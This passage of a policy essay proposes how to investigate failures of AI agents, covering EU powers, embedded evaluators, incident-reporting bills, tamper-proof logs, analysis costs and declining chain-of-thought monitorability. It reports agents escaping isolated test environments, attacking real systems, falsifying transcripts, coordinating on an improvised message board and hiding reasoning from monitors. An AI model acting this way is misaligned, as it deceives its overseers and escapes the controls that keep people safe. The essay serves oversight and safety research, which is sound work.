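The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached real systems. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and a test that was meant to stay isolated but didn't does not clearly fit that definition. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission's strongest powers will have the least force over the kind of testing in which several of the most serious known incidents began.

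Even a successful case might not explain why the agents attacked. The Commission could establish that OpenAI assessed its risks badly, and fine the company, without learning how training had shaped the research model. Its power to investigate systemic risks is more relevant to that question, but companies under threat of a fine have good reason to answer only what the Commission asks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

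Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outsiders regular access by agreement. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with an agreed scope of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees had access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

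OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could shorten the time before an outsider learns of a failure, because an assessor already on site doesn't need to negotiate access after an incident. Assessors can also spend months learning which records exist and whom to ask, whereas the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only days.

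Anthropic compared the METR staff working there to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily presence but not their authority, because bank supervisors act under laws that a bank can't cancel, while METR's access rests on an agreement. METR also works inside both companies, so a dispute with one could affect its relations with the other. Who settles disagreements about a redaction clause matters more than how the clause is worded.

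### Proposals for an independent investigator

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in late July 2026 METR called for companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or review them closely. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedy addressed the cause.

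To answer those questions, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining a model to see what changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

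METR would be an obvious choice to do the work, so it has an interest in this proposal. But the proposal's list includes access to the main model and its training, which outsiders lacked in the Hugging Face inquiry. A law would still have to require this access, or each company could decide which incidents were serious enough to let anyone see.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced on 25 June 2026, would supply one part of such a law. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), summarising a Reuters story, reports that companies would have to notify the US Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain incidents, including those in which a model tries to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards. The bill could therefore cover a model's escape even if nobody was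 hurt. The department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats. Moran described the bill as an early-warning measure. As reported, it would give the government a right to be notified but would not set up a body to establish causes.

A broader draft law by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte also includes incident reporting. Moran thinks a separate bill is more likely to pass, because disagreements over issues such as overriding state laws have stalled broader AI legislation.

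Other proposals rely on cooperation. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. They chose NIST because it does not enforce rules against companies. Their model is the confidential aviation safety reporting system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. People could report near misses without revealing their names outside the hub, and its staff could follow up credible threats. A voluntary hub would be good at finding patterns across many companies, but much less useful when a company preferred to stay silent.

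A proposal for Utah is closer to a safety board. Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, designed a process in which officials, developers and industry experts would investigate failures together, focusing on root causes and prevention. Utah exempts some AI companies from certain rules so that they can test products under supervision. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, those companies would pledge to publish the findings. This is more practical than a general appeal for openness because Utah can offer the exemptions in return. But it would reach only companies that want them, and Sipics thinks a consistent federal approach is some way off.

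### Objections to an investigation board

Companies may fear that a candid investigation would help people sue them. Transport law keeps the NTSB's reports out of court for this reason, and an AI board's reports could have the same protection. The protection would not cover the underlying facts, and it should not, because injured people need them. The plaintiffs in the Benavides case had to get Tesla's data for themselves, and a protected safety report would not have stopped them. A board would also need to be separate from the body that imposes fines. The Commission both investigates and imposes fines, and Australia's planned regulator may do the same.

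Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI than for most machines. An investigator who examines how a company trained a model may learn information worth a great deal to competitors. Publishing instructions for a successful attack could also help criminals. Croxton and colleagues would let only government agencies see sensitive technical details, which would protect the company but stop outside researchers from checking the analysis. A sensible compromise would let investigators see everything and publish what they find about the causes, with someone other than the company deciding what to remove.

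The cost looks manageable. Croxton and colleagues estimated that their hub would need $10 million to $25 million a year, or 7 to 17 per cent of the NTSB's budget request. Full investigations would cost more per case than collecting reports, so a board would have to choose which incidents to investigate. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May 2026, and not all of them would deserve months of work. But money would not guarantee competent staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government's plan provided for people to investigate serious AI incidents.

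Jurisdiction is the hardest of these problems to solve through national law. In the Medicare case, the harm occurred in Australia, while the company and most of the evidence were in the United States. Aviation has a workable solution in Annex 13. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the manufacturer's country takes part. An AI agreement could do the same. Australia's review was meant to inform work on common international standards for reporting incidents.

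The comparison with air crashes is imperfect because the country leading a crash investigation usually has the wreckage and the recorders, while a country attacked by an AI agent may have only its own server logs. These can show what the agent did but seldom why. An Australian board investigating an American company's model would need an American board or the company to hand over the transcripts and run the model. The EU has more leverage than most governments because it can threaten fines and restrict access to a large market. Smaller countries would depend on a treaty or on the company's willingness to help.

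## What capacity would failures of advanced agents require?

A legal right to investigate is little use if the company has deleted the transcripts or nobody can analyse them in time. The incidents of 2026 showed most of what investigators lacked. No law or standard yet requires everything in the specification below, and its figures are judgements based on those incidents.

| Requirement | Minimum | Reason |
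|---|---|---|
| Protected logs | Every input, output and action, with its time, copied at once to storage outside the agents' reach, plus a second record from another system | Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, which also lacked action times |
| Preserved model and environment | The exact version and settings in working order, with snapshots of files and tools | Outsiders could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack |
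| Retention | 12 months for agents that could do serious harm, and longer once anyone finds an incident | Anthropic found one incident after about seven months |
| Computing power | Enough to read the whole record several times in a day and rerun a model thousands of times | Small effects can take more than 800 runs of each version to detect |
| Independent analysis tools | Models from at least two companies that did not build the suspect model | GPT-5.6 Sol analysed an attack in which it had taken part |
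| Team | Nine people with defined roles | One investigator rarely has every skill a case needs |

### Logs that agents cannot alter

During the Hugging Face attack, some agents broke out of their isolated software environments and interfered with the program that ran their commands. Wijk and colleagues describe a transcript in which an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run instead.

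The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured a delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of extra storage per event. For a run of 1,400 actions, that is less than a tenth of a second and about 0.7 megabytes. But a hash chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, so it would not have detected the false output.

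In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by making an agent's software omit a reply or invent a sentence in 28 runs. The hash chain passed its check every time. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records can also go wrong by accident. The widely used program SWE-agent left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, because it rejected certain replies without recording them or the rejections.

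A second record, which the agent's own software does not write, is a much better safeguard. When Dai and colleagues compared agents' records with a second record of this kind, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Panels of three people who carefully read a different set of records did less well, flagging 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the clean ones.

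Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains that sealing a log cannot replace the second record, because if an agent omits an action from its log, the remaining entries still pass every check. A mail gateway that logs each outgoing email would reveal a missing email. The second record should be made where actions take effect, such as at the edge of a company's network. A copy of what the model asked for would not have revealed the hidden command at OpenAI.

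Standards have not caught up with this research. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and the European draft EN 18229-1 was awaiting approval. VDE, a German engineering association, says the European draft is meant to support the EU AI Act and covers which events to log. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, a working-group draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields leave out details such as an email's recipient. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with a hash chain and optional signatures, and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one for agents' conversations. None of these IETF drafts has legal force. Zhao recommends that future guidance name a second record-keeper for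 every kind of consequential action, which would address the gap that hash chains leave.

### Keeping the model and the logs

OpenAI said it had encrypted the research model after the attack. Encryption may preserve a model, but investigators also need a secure place to run it. A preservation rule should therefore require a working copy, along with the files and tool states needed for a replay.

Twelve months of logs would have covered the delay at Anthropic with some margin. But nobody knows how many older incidents remain undiscovered, so even 12 months may be too short.

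Text takes up little storage. At about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would need 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Snapshots of an agent's files could be far larger. Privacy and security are more serious concerns than storage, because an agent's logs can contain customers' emails, medical details and passwords. A thief could steal roughly 12 times as much from a company that keeps logs for a year as from one that keeps them for 30 days. Logs of hacking incidents may also contain working instructions for an attack.

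Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the privacy risk by encrypting each event with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. However, anyone who obtains the key to a whole batch can read everything in it.

Their recorder also leaves out the model's chain of thought, partly because it can reveal private information and trade secrets, and developers' contracts may forbid logging it. That is reasonable if two companies only disagree about what an agent did, but investigators also need the reasoning to find out why the agent did it. A fair compromise would be to encrypt the reasoning, record every access to it, and delete it after 12 months if nobody has reported an incident. Customers who don't want the developer to store their data could keep the encrypted copy themselves. For an agent that only summarises public web pages,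 keeping the reasoning for 30 days might be enough.

### How much analysis would one incident take?

The Hugging Face attack provides a basis for an estimate. The base case uses these assumptions:

- There are 1,300 transcripts, about as many as the outside investigators had.
- Each averages five million tokens. Wijk and colleagues say only that most were very long, often many millions of tokens.
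- One token is about 0.75 words.
- AI models read 400 million tokens a minute, the limit OpenAI set for the third visit.
- A person reads 300 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

One pass covers 6.5 billion tokens, which AI models take about 16 minutes to read. At 0.75 words per token and 300 words per minute, one person would need 16.25 million minutes, or about 135 years of work.

| Scenario | Tokens | AI models, one pass | People, one reading |
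|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.5 billion | 16 minutes | 135 person-years |
| Transcripts average 1 million tokens | 1.3 billion | 3 minutes | 27 person-years |
| People skim at 600 words a minute | 6.5 billion | 16 minutes | 68 person-years |
| AI models read 40 million tokens a minute | 6.5 billion | 2.7 hours | 135 person-years |
| 30,000 transcripts | 150 billion | 6.3 hours | 3,125 person-years |

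The limit on the first visit was 40 million tokens a minute. At that speed, 12 passes, each looking for a different kind of behaviour, would take over 32 hours instead of just over three. The last row shows what might happen if investigators had to read every agent in a test that launched tens of thousands.

People cannot read the whole record under any of these assumptions. AI models can read faster, but their conclusions are not necessarily reliable. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the AI readers identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of one set of runs, but the share of their citations that they called corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A person therefore needs to check the evidence for each important conclusion.

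People also need to read a sample of the excerpts that the models marked as harmless. The base case contains 650,000 excerpts of 10,000 tokens, and each takes 25 minutes to read. Two full-time readers could read about 2,300 in 12 weeks, or 0.35 per cent. Suppose they read 300 random excerpts that had been marked as harmless, which takes 125 hours, and find no misconduct. They can then be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of such excerpts contain any. But 1 per cent could still be about 6,500 excerpts, so sampling can show that a behaviour was uncommon but can't rule it out.

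Reruns also require computing power. If each rerun has to process a million tokens of history, comparing two versions 40 times each takes 80 million tokens. Detecting a small effect with 800 runs of each version takes 1.6 billion tokens. Investigators should also arrange access to analysis models before an incident. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards interfered with their work on hacking transcripts until OpenAI switched them off.

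### The team and its cost

A team of nine could cover the work on one large incident. It would include a lead investigator, an evidence custodian, two engineers to restore and rerun the system, two specialists in experiments and statistics, two readers who know the agent's field of work, and one engineer to run the analysis software. The lead should ask someone who did not develop the main explanation to argue for its strongest rival.

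Twelve weeks of work by nine people is about 2.2 person-years. At the NTSB's average of $241,000 per employee, that costs roughly $520,000. Computing could add about $400,000, judging by what OpenAI gave its outside investigators. A public body should budget for its own computing so that its ability to investigate doesn't depend on a gift from the company.

Two such teams could complete about eight investigations a year for $7.5 million, or 5 per cent of the NTSB's budget for operations. This is probably a low estimate, because it leaves out offices and managers and because people who have trained AI models may cost more.

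### What each stage has to settle

| Time since detection | What investigators should establish | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Which agents acted, what they can still reach and whether the harm is continuing | Whether to stop or restrict the agents, and whom to warn |
| Days 2 to 7 | An agreed sequence of events, and whether other agents have done the same | Whether to keep, widen or lift the restrictions |
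| Weeks 2 to 13 | A cause that experiments support over its rivals | Which repair to make, and how to test it before normal use resumes |
| Months 4 to 12 | What in training or management produced the behaviour, and whether it has recurred | Whether to change training, other models or the rules |

This timetable is demanding but realistic for an organisation with full access. The UK institute stopped its tests on the first day, and both it and Anthropic reached a fuller diagnosis within 13 weeks. The last stage has to be long because a failure may recur only after months of normal use, as Waymo's did.

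Investigators should copy the records in the first 24 hours. Copying doesn't answer any of the questions, but every later stage depends on it. They should also publish early findings along with the rival explanations they haven't yet ruled out. If Anthropic had done that in July, its readers would have known that recklessness was still a possible explanation.

### Stopping early or waiting for a cause

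An operator who can estimate how often a failure occurs and how much it costs can decide whether to stop an agent without knowing why it failed. Suppose the retailer would pay $500 a day for staff to do the agent's housekeeping, and another wrong deletion would cost $200,000. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if the chance of another wrong deletion is above 0.25 per cent a day (500 ÷ 200,000). If the agent does one job a day and goes wrong in one run out of fifty, the chance is 2 per cent a day, which is eight times the threshold.

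After the July incident, the UK institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, three weeks before the institute published its study of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. The institute did not need to wait for that study, because limits on internet access reduce the danger whether an agent is reckless or confused.

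OpenAI, by contrast, let its test continue after the June alert, although staff knew that agents had improvised a message board. According to a passage quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI later estimated that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

However, stopping an agent on early evidence has drawbacks. A hospital may depend on an agent that would be dangerous to switch off suddenly, and staff would learn to ignore alarms that were often false. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a developer can choose something between doing nothing and withdrawing a model, such as accepting a less useful agent in return for stricter monitoring. The retailer could keep its agent and require a person to approve deletions. Waiting to find the cause makes more sense before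 a permanent repair, since a repair based on the wrong explanation may leave the danger in place.

### When the reasoning is harder to see

The specification depends heavily on models writing down their reasoning, which they may soon do less. In December 2026 the UK institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the results. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.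 The institute did not measure how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models improve, though it calls its measures imperfect. Investigators would mainly lose a source of ideas about what to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even with a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model, investigators would still have to work out the right questions to ask. They would also find it harder to persuade decision-makers to act. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, ranks chains of thought among the most compelling evidence for doing so.

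The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. It helped in all three test models whose reasoning had become less useful. But researchers had altered those models for the experiment, and developers would have to choose to add the stage.

If investigators have preserved the exact model and everything it read, they can run the text through it again and examine its activations, even if it wrote no reasoning. Henry points out that neither the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack nor OpenAI's own describes any such examination. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for this are immature. They also warn that future systems might store memories in a form people can't read, or keep changing their weights between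 sessions. Investigators would then have to preserve the memory and the weights as they were at the moment of failure, because a version number would no longer identify the model.

### Groups of agents, several companies and open models

A large group of agents is harder to investigate than the same number of separate ones. Among the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, there were 719,400 pairs that might have influenced each other. Investigators can restart one agent while keeping the others' messages fixed, but this won't show how the others would have responded to that agent's new behaviour. Logs should therefore record who asked for each action. A draft audit architecture submitted to the IETF would do this by linking each action to the user's intent, the delegation of the task and the permission.

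When the agents belong to several companies, each company may hold only part of the record and have a reason to dispute the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that each company regularly publish a short fingerprint of its log on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. Others could then detect if a company rewrote its earlier entries. A company could still refuse to hand over its log, so investigators would need the power to order all the companies to preserve and produce their records at the same time.

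Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, present almost the opposite problem to OpenAI's research model. Outsiders can rerun the model and examine its activations, because the developer cannot take back downloaded copies. But the developer receives no transcripts, and a criminal who runs the model may keep none or may have modified it. Investigators would have to rely on seized computers, the victims' servers and the companies that rented out the machines. Hugging Face recovered many of the attackers' actions this way, from an outside machine. If none of the transcript survives, investigators may be unable to establish a motive.

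Even with complete records, investigators may not have time for every case. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026. Two teams that together finish eight cases a year would need five and a half years to investigate them all. Investigators should prioritise cases that involve severe harm, unfamiliar behaviour or widely used models. They should also investigate a few apparently minor cases at random, because first impressions may be wrong.

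### One board, shared laboratories or a pool of experts

A central investigation board would build up experience and could recognise the same fault in different industries. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), so if one of those models had a fault, a bank, a hospital and a retailer might each report it as a separate problem. But a new board would take years to recruit staff and might develop a queue like the one in the NTSB's highway office. It would also know less about medicine or banking than the regulators in those fields.

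Those regulators could instead lead investigations and share a laboratory that preserves models, runs experiments and supplies specialists. Each would keep its existing powers and knowledge of its industry, and none would have to hire its own experts on AI models. However, regulators might compete for the laboratory's time after a major incident, and some failures, such as the Hugging Face attack, don't belong to any one sector.

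A standing pool of outside experts would be the quickest to set up and the easiest to expand. Trout and colleagues propose something similar for insurance, in which insurers would approve panels of AI specialists in advance, encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and share data on incidents. This would provide funding, but an insurer mainly needs to know whether a policy covers the loss, and may have little reason to pay for months of investigation into the model's training. Incidents without a claim might not be investigated at all. Experts in the pool may also have worked for the developer or hope to.

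The shared laboratory is the best place to start, because a central board would need one too. It should have a small permanent team with legal power to obtain records and run models. Sector regulators could lead cases in their own industries, and the permanent team could lead the rest. Outside experts would help when several large incidents happen at once, if they disclose their ties to developers and the permanent staff decide which explanations to test.
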